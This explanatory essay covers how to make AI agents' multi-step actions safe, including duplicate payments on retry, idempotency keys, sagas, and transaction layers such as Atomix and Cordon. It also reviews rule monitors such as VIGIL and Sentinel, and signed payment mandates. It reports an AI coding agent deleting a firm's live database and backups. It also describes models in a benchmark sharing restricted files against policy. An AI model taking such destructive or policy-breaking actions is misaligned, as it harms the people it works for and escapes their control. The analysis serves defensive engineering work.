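An agent tries to move 3,000 from Operations to Reserve with two tool calls, a withdrawal and a deposit. The withdrawal succeeds, but the agent's software crashes before the deposit, so the combined balance falls from 40,000 to 37,000. The floor check still passes because the balance is well above the 32,000 floor. A 3,000 payment to a supplier would have left the same total, so the total alone doesn't show that the transfer failed.

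A guard that can only block actions can't make the missing deposit. A rule that transfers must leave the combined balance unchanged would reveal the loss, but only if the program applying the rule has a record that the withdrawal was half of a transfer and that no deposit is still pending.

A transaction can also run twice. Suppose the agent pays a supplier's invoice for 2,500. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost and the agent receives a timeout error. The agent tries again, and the bank pays another 2,500. The duplicate passes all three of the firm's rules because each payment is below 5,000, the supplier's total for the day is below 6,000, and the firm still holds 35,000.

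### Why a timeout is ambiguous

When an agent's payment request times out, the bank may never have received it, may have paid but its reply was lost, or may be about to pay. The agent gets the same error in all three cases. If it always retries, it will sometimes pay twice, and if it never retries, some suppliers will go unpaid.

To avoid paying twice, an agent can check the list of payments and retry only if the payment is missing. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, shows that this works if the payment is visible when the agent checks, but fails if the request is still in flight. For example, the agent gives up waiting at 10:00:30, finds no payment a second later, and sends the request again. The bank makes that payment at 10:00:32, then pays again when the original request arrives at 10:00:40.

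Some operations are *idempotent*, meaning that they are safe to repeat because running them twice has the same result as running them once. Marking an invoice as settled is idempotent, but subtracting money is not. A tool that writes a new balance of 17,000 can do so twice without harm, whereas a tool that subtracts 3,000 from the current balance will take 6,000 if it runs twice. Subtracting from the current balance, as the earlier advice on lost updates recommends, therefore protects the balance from other agents but makes retries more dangerous.

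### Idempotency keys

The usual solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores each key with the request's result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that a request takes effect exactly once if every retry carries the original request's key and the agent keeps retrying until it receives an acknowledgement. The shared key ensures that at most one of the requests has an effect, and the repeated retries ensure that at least one does. This also covers the request that was still in flight, because the bank recognizes its key when it arrives late.

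The service must record the key and the effect together. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the draft specification for Tempo payment sessions does not ensure this. The draft adds a charge to the running total before returning the response. If the response is lost and the service has no lasting record of the request, a retry can add the charge again. The repaired version stores the key, the cost and the result in one atomic step.

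The caller also has to send a key. The same analysis examined a checkout service whose ordinary web interface requires a key for any operation that changes a checkout. The service's interface for MCP, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, has a field for the key but makes it optional. An agent could therefore send a valid request to complete a purchase with nothing to identify a retry.

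### When the agent rewrites the request

When ordinary software retries a request, it usually resends the stored copy, but a language model may write a new one. The payment description might be "Invoice 118" the first time and "Payment for invoice 118" the second, even though both requests are for the same payment.

Whether the key survives this depends on how the software creates it. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute it from four items:

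$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{action type},\ \text{payload},\ \text{time period}).$$

A hash function turns its input into a short code, and almost any change to the input changes the code. The payload is the content of the request, so the new description produces a new key, and the bank treats the retry as a new payment. The same happens if a different agent takes over or the retry falls into the next time period. The method can also cause the bank to ignore a genuine payment. If the firm owes a supplier for two deliveries of 2,500 each and the requests are worded identically, the second payment gets the same key as the first.

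When a request reuses a key, Stripe, a payment processor, compares its details with the original and returns an error if they differ. This initially prevents a duplicate, but an agent might respond to the error by generating a new key. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a new key can start a second operation. Before changing a request, the caller should check that the original has not succeeded and is not still running. Keys can be removed from Stripe's system once they are 24 hours old, and reusing a removed key creates a new request. An agent that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday may therefore pay twice even if it changes nothing.

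A safer design has ordinary software create the key before the first attempt and save it where the model can't alter it. The software could derive the key from the invoice number, so that rewording the description doesn't change the key. But if the firm pays an invoice in two instalments, a key based only on its number would block the second, so someone still has to specify which requests count as the same payment.

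### Checking before retrying

When a service doesn't accept keys, checking before a retry is still much better than retrying without checking. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a software wrapper that does this. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits, then checks whether the intended result is already in place. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the wrapper retries only if it returns false.

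The experiment used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed updates, partial results and conflicts at three rates. At the highest rate, the chance of a timeout was 35%.

The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate action. Each percentage comes from 25 runs, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wrapper had no effect.

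| Task | Fault level | Blind retry | With wrapper | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.050 |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.062 |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.004 |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.016 |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting, but two of the six results narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05 (one of them is 0.0502 before rounding). The direction is consistent, so I wouldn't doubt the effect for that reason. The comparison is a bigger weakness, because the prompt told the blind-retry agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The 72% and 76% figures therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary agent would duplicate its work.

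The remaining 20% is puzzling because the wrapper also attaches keys, which should have prevented all duplicates. Either the simulated tools didn't honour the keys or the keys changed between attempts.

In a separate test on the customer task, checking without retrying produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for checking and then retrying, and 42% for blind retries. It also completed more tasks than the other two methods. The difference between the two checking methods may be due to chance, but most of the benefit came from the check.

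Completion rates can hide duplicate actions. At the highest fault level, the wrapped agent completed every customer activation by the paper's measure, even though a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate action. The stated condition for success covers the customer's status and activation time, but not the number of welcome messages.

### Sagas and compensation

Keys prevent an action from running twice, but they don't finish a transfer that stopped halfway. The classic method for handling such a transfer comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addresses long transactions that hold database resources and delay shorter ones, much as an agent would if it locked an account while reasoning. A *saga* divides the long transaction into a chain of small ones, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole chain completes or compensating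 transactions run to "amend a partial execution".

Each step $T_i$ therefore needs a compensation $C_i$. If step $j$ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ \dots,\ T_{j-1},\ C_{j-1},\ \dots,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

In the firm's transfer, $T_1$ takes 3,000 from Operations and $T_2$ adds it to Reserve. If $T_2$ fails, $C_1$ returns the 3,000 to Operations, and the firm again has 40,000.

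Timeouts can also cause errors in a saga. If the deposit into Reserve goes through but its reply is lost, the saga treats the deposit as failed and returns 3,000 to Operations. Operations then shows 20,000 and Reserve 23,000, so the combined balance is 3,000 too high. The system has to establish whether a step happened before compensating for earlier ones. The compensation can also time out, so it needs its own idempotency key.

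### What compensation cannot restore

"Amend" is a weaker term than "undo" because an amended action can still leave effects behind. If the agent emails a supplier that payment is on its way and the payment then fails, it can send a correction, but the supplier has already read the first message. If the agent orders stock and then cancels, the supplier may keep a fee of 150. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* applies a similar standard to payments, and counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

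Compensation also can't reverse decisions that other agents made in the meantime. While the 3,000 is missing, the combined balance is 37,000. Another agent tries to make an approved payment of 5,500, which would leave 31,500, so the floor check rejects it. A moment later the saga restores the 3,000. The payment would now leave 34,500, but the agent may already have told the supplier to expect it next week.

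The order of the steps affects how serious the problem is. If the saga adds the money to Reserve before taking it from Operations, the combined balance temporarily shows as 43,000. Another agent can then make an approved payment of 10,000, which appears to leave 33,000. If the withdrawal from Operations fails and the saga takes the 3,000 back out of Reserve, the firm has 30,000, which is below its floor. Withdrawing the money first is safer for this rule, because the temporarily low balance may cause a mistaken refusal, which is usually easier to repair than an overspend.

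### How Atomix separates running from settling

Many of these failures happen because systems treat a tool's effects as final as soon as the tool returns. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their tools. An agent calls tools as usual, but their effects become final only when the whole transaction commits.

How Atomix handles a call depends on what the tool does:

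| Type of effect | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a database write | Runs immediately | Atomix accepts the result as final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Reversible at a cost, such as a refundable booking | Runs immediately | Atomix accepts the result as final | Atomix runs the compensation, but a fee may remain |
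| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | Waits in a private staging area | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email or bank transfer | Waits | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix runs the bookings immediately, so the agent receives real confirmation numbers, but it holds the email in a queue and tells the agent only that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. A plain saga would have no useful way to compensate for an email that had already been sent.

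Under this arrangement, the hotel and anyone else who looks at its records can see the booking before the transaction commits.

### When Atomix lets a transaction settle

The developers who install Atomix choose what belongs in one transaction. The software that coordinates the agents must first *seal* the transaction, declaring that it will include no further reads or effects. Atomix must then establish that all earlier work on the same data is finished.

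It does this with numbers called *epochs*, which it assigns in increasing order. Let $R(T)$ be the set of resources that transaction $T$ has read or may change, and let $e(T)$ be the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. Each resource $r$ also has a *frontier*. The coordinating software may raise a frontier to a given number only after every transaction with a lower epoch that touches the resource has finished. Transaction $T$ may settle only if

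$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in R(T).$$

Suppose the firm's transfer has epoch 7, and a payment from Operations that has epoch 5 is still running. The frontier for Operations can't rise above 5, so the transfer waits, even if Reserve is ready. Once the payment finishes, the frontier can rise to 7.

Atomix then checks whether anything the transfer read has changed. If the payment went through, the Operations balance is different, so Atomix aborts the transfer and restarts it from the new balance. If the payment aborted, the balance is unchanged and the transfer can settle. Developers can add a check of the whole transaction at this point. In one test without such a check, Atomix committed all 22 invalid transactions because it has no built-in rules about what a transaction should achieve.

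### Recovery from injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4.1, making each tool call fail with a fixed probability. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates, unfinished effects or failed compensations. In a separate test, they used a real mail and webhook receiver to count messages that should never have been sent.

The table compares Atomix with three alternatives. Checkpoint and replay saves the agent's state and reruns the work from there after a fault.

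| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Wrongly sent messages, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No transaction layer | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Six methods, including the last two in the table, scored only 0–7% at the higher fault rate. But Atomix and checkpoint-and-replay differed by one task out of 30, and a larger comparison of 114 runs at the lower fault rate also found no clear difference. The evidence doesn't favour Atomix over the simpler method for recovery alone.

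The methods differed much more clearly in the message test. Replaying the work caused messages to be sent again, and compensation couldn't recall messages that had already gone out. Atomix made no errors and still delivered all 500 legitimate messages, so it wasn't avoiding errors by blocking everything. Two other methods also made no errors, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

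The results also depended on the type of fault. When the only fault was a lost reply after a successful action, Atomix completed 63% of tasks cleanly, checkpoint and replay completed 57%, and the other methods completed between 20% and 43%. When the only fault was duplicate delivery, having no transaction layer did best, at 73%, compared with 67% for Atomix. That difference means little with 30 tasks in each group, but the results don't show that Atomix helped with duplicates on this benchmark. Atomix did have a large advantage in a simulated test with more frequent duplicates.

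The researchers deliberately set these fault rates high, and they tested their own implementations of the alternative methods, not commercial products. The prototype runs as a single process, so the results don't cover a crash in a system spread over several machines.

### What Atomix depends on

Developers have to describe each tool correctly. When the researchers labelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix wrongly sent 300 of the 500 messages. In another test, they left out some of the resources a tool touched, and 66 of 200 trials broke an invariant. Listing too many resources only made agents wait.

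Even with correct descriptions, Atomix can't make every transaction all-or-nothing. If the firm must pay two suppliers through outside banks or pay neither, Atomix holds both payments until commit and then sends them one after the other. If the second fails permanently, the first has already been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software above the tools can prevent this. The banks would have to offer a way to reserve a payment and confirm it later. Atomix can only retry, stop, and record which payment went out so that a person can deal with it.

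### Sagas for several agents

When several agents share a task, the system also has to track which steps depend on which. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) extends sagas with a graph of these dependencies. If a flight booking fails, the system can use the graph to cancel only the hotel and train bookings that relied on it. SagaLLM also stores completed actions, the reasons for them and the remaining constraints outside the language model. Separate agents with short, specialized instructions check each plan.

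The tests, from March 2025, used four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. In the dinner problem, Claude 3.7 had to revise its plan after a flight delay. Its new schedule left a turkey unattended in the oven, halved the driving time to the airport and served dinner half an hour late, although the instructions ruled out all three. In the wedding problem, a traffic accident happened at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leave for the airport after the accident, although he had already arrived there at 12:40.

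That last error can cause duplicate payments. An agent that revises its plan after a failure and loses track of a completed payment will schedule it again, probably as a new request with a new key. A sensible protection is to keep a record of completed payments outside the model, where the agent can't rewrite it.

There is little evidence that SagaLLM's compensation works reliably. Chang and Geng describe individual schedules and explain how SagaLLM would repair them, but report no success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic accident correctly, yet their table shows a workable schedule from GPT-o1, which they criticize as too cautious. The travel bookings illustrate the design, and the experiments involved no real bookings, payments or cancellations. The experiments offer some evidence that models of that period lost track of past actions, but very little about whether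 compensation works when a hotel refuses a refund.

### A deleted production database

The best-documented production incident here had a much simpler cause. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes car rental software, described it on 25 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the day before, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had taken nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it, using a single call to the company's infrastructure provider, Railway.

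This deletion was a single, plainly destructive step. A step check that blocked the deletion of live databases would have stopped it without needing a record of earlier calls. Atomicity wouldn't have helped, because the deletion ran once and finished. Atomix could have held the call as irreversible, but would have released it at commit unless another check rejected it.

The backups should have made the deletion reversible, but the same call to the provider's interface erased both them and the database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, although the company eventually recovered its data.

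First-hand accounts of agents paying twice are harder to find, but this is only weak evidence that it rarely happens. A missing database stops a business within minutes, while two payments of 2,500 to a regular supplier look like payments for two separate invoices. A firm that does notice can ask for its money back without telling anyone else.

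## Checking the whole transaction against written rules

If the firm's owner writes her rules in a form that a program can check and tells the software which steps belong to one transaction, the software can wait until the agent has finished, test all its work together, and let it take effect only if it passes. With the three payments of 2,500 to one supplier, it would find the total of 7,500 and ask for the missing approval before any money left. The results with declared rules are a benchmark for methods that have to infer the rules.

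### How Cordon holds back a task

Cordon, the system from Chen and colleagues, treats each task that a user delegates as one transaction. It works in five stages:

1. Changes to local files go into a shadow copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else can.
2. Emails, payments and other outside effects wait in a queue.
3. Every result gets an identifier, and Cordon records which later results, file changes and messages drew on it.
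4. Before anything commits, Cordon checks the file changes, the queue, these records and the agent's permissions together.
5. If they pass, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends the queued messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Like Atomix, Cordon holds irreversible effects until commit, but it also records where each result came from. In the Cordon paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it, and posts the summary to a chat channel. Each step is routine, and a filter that searches messages for the key may find nothing, because the summary can reveal the secret in other words. Cordon's record links the log to the summary and the summary to the message, and a rule forbids any such path from a secret to an unauthorized destination. A firm could use such a record to require that every payment trace back to an approved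 invoice.

Cordon can make all its file changes take effect together, but it has to send outside effects, such as messages, separately. If it crashes while sending a message, it doesn't send the message again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. The prototype's shadow copy covers only files, so the firm's account database would need its own way to hold changes back.

### What Cordon's tests measured

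Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows and ran them with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With no defence, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. Existing defences, which the researchers adapted for the test, stopped 14, missed 26, and detected the other 5 only after the effect had committed.

The score of 14 combines results from nine kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows, so it reflects how a typical defence performs alone. A firm that ran several together might do better.

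The workflows cover five risks: writing to sensitive files, writing to them through a command, sending out a secret, uploading data derived from a secret, and deleting many files at once. Two are data leaks and none involves account balances, so the result is only indirect evidence about payments.

Two of the paper's case studies each involve a single harmful command. One looked routine but edited a file that controls remote logins, and the other deleted more files than the policy allowed. Cordon caught both by running the commands on a shadow copy, which showed their effects before the real files changed. This is useful, but different from catching a harmful combination of steps that are each acceptable.

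All 45 workflows were risky, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from them. On samples of ordinary tasks, Cordon made little difference to success rates: 90.0% against 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% with or without it on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Approving every flagged transaction lengthened the average risky workflow from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. Rejecting them shortened it to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

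### Who defines success?

Sun and colleagues, writing from Tsinghua University in August 2026, give a more formal definition. An agentic transaction is a bounded, finite sequence of steps that an agent takes to accomplish a task:

$$\tau = \langle r_1, \dots, r_n \rangle, \qquad r_i = (c_i, a_i, f_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the text and tools available to the model at step $i$, $a_i$ is its action, and $f_i$ is the response it receives. The transaction commits only if it satisfies the task's conditions and preserves every invariant. Otherwise, the system must undo or compensate for the transaction's effects.

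Cordon's transaction also covers a whole task, but it includes the agent's permissions, and a change in those permissions starts a new transaction. Under both definitions, somebody has to supply the conditions that the outcome must meet. Cordon's test for a valid commit refers to the user's current intent, but only one of Cordon's nine invariants mentions intent directly, and that one limits the agent's permissions.

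Sun and colleagues' data-analysis agent commits in smaller units than their definition suggests. Each cycle of exploring, executing and validating is its own unit, so one task can commit several times. If a payment agent worked this way, each of the three 2,500 payments might pass validation in a separate cycle.

Their validation also relies partly on the model's confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities $p_i$ that the model assigned to the $m$ tokens it wrote:

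$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i\right).$$

The system compares this figure with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence changes the figure little, the output may not depend on it, and the agent tries again. This may catch careless analysis, but a model given a genuine 3,000 invoice could still be fully confident about paying it from Reserve.

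### Which changes should stop a commit?

Other people can change the data while an agent works, so a check of the whole transaction needs a rule for which changes matter. Suppose an agent has read an approved invoice and is about to pay it. The software could use any of three guards. A *global counter* goes up whenever anything changes in the tables it covers. A *row version* goes up only when somebody edits that invoice. A *predicate* tests the facts that make the payment safe, such as whether the invoice is still approved and unpaid.

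| Change before the payment | Global counter | Row version | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager withdraws approval of the invoice | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A clerk adds a comment to the invoice | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| A clerk adds a comment to another record | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used a test system called ShiftGuard to compare these guards in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. ShiftGuard uses 16 computer-administration tasks, such as deleting an unused file or granting an approved role, and pairs harmful changes with harmless ones. On PostgreSQL, none of the guards allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers had declared. Of 1,600 harmless changes, the global counter blocked all, the row version 80%, and the predicate none.

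These percentages follow closely from the design of the test. A row-version guard blocks an action whenever its row has changed, so 80% is the share of harmless changes that touched the relevant row. The predicate has a perfect score because a harmless change is defined as one that leaves the predicate true. The test shows that the guards work as intended, but a firm would have to examine its own edits to estimate its false-alarm rate.

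The differences can still be large in a busy system. When 16 other programs were writing to the database and 70% of their changes were harmless, agents safely completed 78% of attempts with the predicate, 34% with the row version, and 4% with the global counter.

### When the predicate leaves something out

Zheng and colleagues then introduced five hazards that the declared predicates didn't cover. The predicate guard allowed all five in every trial. In one hazard, an approval expired after the agent had read it, but the predicate checked only that the approval existed.

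The row version and the global counter stopped three of the five hazards, even without a rule about expired approvals, because those three changed the row the agent was about to write. The other two hazards changed separate tables that the test system's global counter didn't cover, so all three guards missed them. In one, the agent added computing capacity after other work had used up the shared quota. A counter that covered every table would have stopped both.

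A coarse guard can therefore catch some problems that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it raises more false alarms. A firm could reasonably combine the two approaches by ignoring changes it knows are harmless, such as edits to a comments field, and having someone review any other change to the row.

Adding the missing condition to the predicate may not be enough. One hazard was deleting a file that another record had just started to use. Zheng and colleagues added a check for such records, which worked if the new record had already been committed. But if the deletion began while the record was still being added, the file was deleted in all 100 trials. The check worked in that case only when both programs had to lock the file's row first. Locking raised the median deletion time slightly, from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds, but every program that can add such a record has to lock the row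 too.

### Version numbers that the model supplies

The row-version guard compares the row's current version with the one the agent read. Some tools require the model to supply the version number it read, which can defeat the guard. Suppose an agent reads version 17 of an invoice but enters 18 in its request. If a manager then withdraws approval before the request is processed, the invoice moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the payment goes through.

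The guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of 3,456 proposals when the models supplied the version numbers, and none when the surrounding software remembered the version instead. The proposals came from three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. Phi-4-mini caused nearly all the failures. It gave the wrong version in 44% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its proposals led to unsafe writes. A separate test of Llama-3.2-3B found a similar rate of 14.8%.

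The Qwen and Gemma models, including larger versions with 27 and 31 billion parameters, nearly always copied the number correctly. More capable models probably do too, but there is little reason to depend on this when the software already has the number.

The explanation an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where any retry would be unsafe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and could read only a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried in 48% of cases. Giving them the current data reduced this to 27%. Telling them that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5%, and naming the condition reduced it to 2%. These results support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that agents should receive an explanation of a conflict, but the guard must still refuse any unsafe retry.

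### Strict and compatible guarantees

The same choice arises for everything an agent reads, including prices, policies and approvals. He and Yu define two guarantees for it.

The strict guarantee, *Cognitive Serializability*, requires every value the software showed the agent to be unchanged at one common moment and to stay valid until the effect is permanent. The policy must also be the same. The weaker guarantee, *Effect-Compatible Cognitive Admission*, lets values change if the proposed action is still acceptable under the current values and policy. A registered rule must test the current values together, while the system keeps them all from changing until the commit.

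Suppose the owner asks an agent to order from the cheapest supplier. The agent finds quotes of 2,400 and 2,500 and chooses the first. Before the order commits, the second supplier cuts its price to 2,300. Under the strict guarantee, the order fails because a price the agent used in its decision has changed. Under the compatible guarantee, the order can commit if the registered rule checks only the budget and the spending limits, but it fails if somebody has also declared that the chosen supplier must be the cheapest.

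The strict guarantee can therefore protect an agent's reason for acting even if nobody wrote that reason as a rule, much as a row version check can catch a hazard that a predicate omits. Enforcing it also blocks more harmless actions. For example, if the owner raised the approval limit from 5,000 to 6,000 while the agent was working, a payment of 3,000 would be rejected even though both limits allow it.

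Outside information makes the strict guarantee harder to provide. A signed quote proves what the price was when the supplier signed it, but the price could change a second later. The supplier would have to hold the price until the order commits, or take part in the commit itself. Neither guarantee prevents errors in the agent's reasoning. If the quotes stay the same but the agent misreads 2,500 as 2,050, even the strict guarantee lets it order from the wrong supplier.

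He and Yu report that their prototype prevented every fault they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to a commit. They designed the test of 28 histories to find errors in the implementation, so its results don't show how many orders the strict guarantee would reject at a real firm.

### Rules about what happened earlier

Some declared rules concern the path an agent takes as well as its final result. Suppose the firm requires an agent to verify a supplier's bank account before paying into it. For every payment $e$, there must be an earlier verification $e'$ of the same account:

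$$\text{pay}(e) \Rightarrow \exists e' \prec e:\ \text{verify}(e') \land \text{account}(e') = \text{account}(e).$$

The last condition is easy to overlook. An agent that verifies one supplier's account and then pays a different supplier has done both steps in the right order but has still broken the rule.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VIGIL*, a monitor for rules of this kind. A language model translates written instructions into formal rules, and a logic solver checks each proposed action against the record of earlier ones. The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check individual actions, and with Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole record.

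| Method | Violations caught, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude as judge | 48 | 5 |

Li and colleagues chose and labelled these runs themselves, and many of the violations depended on earlier events. On two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, the differences were much smaller. On AgentDojo, AgentSpec caught 290 violations and VIGIL caught 298. On SafeAgentBench, AgentSpec caught 231 and VIGIL caught 234.

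VIGIL also decides at the tool call, so its advantage comes from memory and not from waiting until the end. The judge had the whole record too but missed a third of the violations, which agrees with the earlier evidence that a guard needs to extract the right facts from a log as well as store it. When Li and colleagues stopped VIGIL from connecting details across actions, such as which file a command used, the share of violations it caught fell from 96% to 64%.

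VIGIL's remaining errors show two ways written rules can fail. In one case, an agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file, although the rule required a check between the two actions. VIGIL's record contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. In another case, the instructions restricted bulk calendar changes. The language model left out the word "bulk" when it translated the rule, so VIGIL raised a false alarm about a single rescheduled event.

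The original instructions can also be faulty. Li and colleagues ran published sets of agent instructions with simulated outside tools. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One came from Cloudflare's instructions, where an example broke the instructions' own rule about handling secrets. A formal check can expose such a conflict, but someone still has to decide which instruction to follow.

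### Simulating the result

A guard may have the right rule but lack a fact needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file has the harmless title "Team Reference Sheet" but contains pay information that only managers and human resources staff may read. The user has permission to share files, and neither the request nor the title reveals that the folder contains restricted information.

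The PhantomPolicy benchmark contains 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 safe ones. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the policy in 286 of 300 risky runs. Adding the general rules to the models' instructions reduced that number to 122, although the models still lacked facts such as which files had restrictions. The standard instructions told the models to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably increased violations.

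Wu and Gong also built a guard called Sentinel, which keeps a separate record of the organization's people, documents and permissions. Before an action runs, Sentinel applies the action's expected effects to a temporary copy of that record and tests the result against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it, or asks the user to clarify. A similar guard at the firm would subtract a proposed payment from a copy of the balances and check that at least 32,000 remained. Unlike Cordon, Sentinel predicts the effect without running the action, so it depends on an accurate description of what each tool does.

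Sentinel correctly classified 93.0% of 599 runs, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that checked only visible text. Sentinel raised five false alarms and missed 37 of 304 violations. Wu and Gong count 10 of those as misses because Sentinel asked for clarification instead of blocking the action.

These results assume a complete record of the relevant facts, and the same researchers wrote the cases and the rules. In a separate experiment, they took cases that Sentinel caught every time with the full record, then randomly removed people, documents and other items from that record. Sentinel caught 87% of the cases with 90% of the items left, and 52% with half left. Removing one frequently used outside contact reduced the share caught by 23 percentage points.

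False alarms stayed at zero, so a firm might not notice that its guard was working from an incomplete record. The experiment covers email and file sharing, but a payment guard could fail the same way if one supplier appeared under two unlinked names.

### Signed payment mandates

Declared rules usually apply to every transaction, but a payment mandate can describe the particular transaction a user wants. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 because, according to AP2, existing payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy". The first version used three signed records, called intent, cart and payment mandates, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

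AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Either can serve as evidence in a later dispute.

The user doesn't have to be present when the agent buys something. Eco, a vendor, describes the process in its summary of version 0.2. The user first signs an *open mandate*, which sets constraints on the purchase and identifies the agent allowed to use it. Once the agent has a specific checkout, it signs a *closed mandate* with its own key. The verifying parties receive both mandates and check the closed one against every constraint in the open one. The open mandate should expire as soon as the agent has had enough time to finish the task.

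The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which can carry these mandates, requires the checkout mandate to include the full checkout terms and the seller's authorization. The buyer's side signs data that includes the seller's signature, so neither party can later change the terms without detection.

Suppose the owner signs an open mandate for 40 boxes of paper at no more than 900. If the agent tries to buy 60 boxes, or pay 950, the check fails. Unlike a general spending limit, the mandate shows the verifier what the owner wanted.

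It still covers only part of the intended transaction. The seller can check the order and the price but normally can't see the firm's combined balance, so two valid purchases could together take the firm below its floor. The mandates also don't establish that the agent recorded the payment correctly in the firm's books or updated its stock, so the firm needs its own checks for those steps.

The mandate also can't enforce a constraint that the owner left out. If she wants the money to come from Operations, she has to say so in a form that the protocol can express and the verifier can check. Otherwise, the agent could sign a valid closed mandate that draws on Reserve. In a dispute, the signed records would show that the agent had stayed within its authority, even though it had spent the money she was keeping for her tax bill.

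## Inferring the rules from schemas and records of normal use

Few firms have written all their rules in a form a program can check. A detector can try to infer the missing rules from other material, and how much it recovers depends on what it is allowed to read.

| What the detector may read | Example at the firm | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and instructions in ordinary language | A prompt telling the agent to get approval above 5,000 | Rules that somebody stated, but not for a program |
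| Database schema and tool signatures | An invoices table with a "status" column | Which records belong together, and what the fields seem to mean |
| Records of past normal use | Two years of payments | Conditions that have always held so far |
| The current history alone | This morning's reads and payments | Conflicts such as lost updates |

A *schema* lists a database's tables and columns, and a tool's *signature* lists its inputs and outputs. A detector needs at least the current history, which is enough for the graph test for serializability. That test does not show how low the firm's balances may go, so a detector needs other material to find that limit.

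### Rules that somebody has already stated

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that derives checkable rules mainly from an agent's instructions. It sends the instructions and tool descriptions to a language model, which turns them into rules about what the agent may say, the order of its actions and the inputs it may give to tools. The model must extract only rules that the text states directly, and it returns an empty list if it finds none. A language model then judges whether a recorded run followed the rules.

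AgentPex can extract the approval rule for payments above 5,000 if the firm's instructions mention it, but it can't extract the 32,000 floor if the owner has told only her accountant about it.

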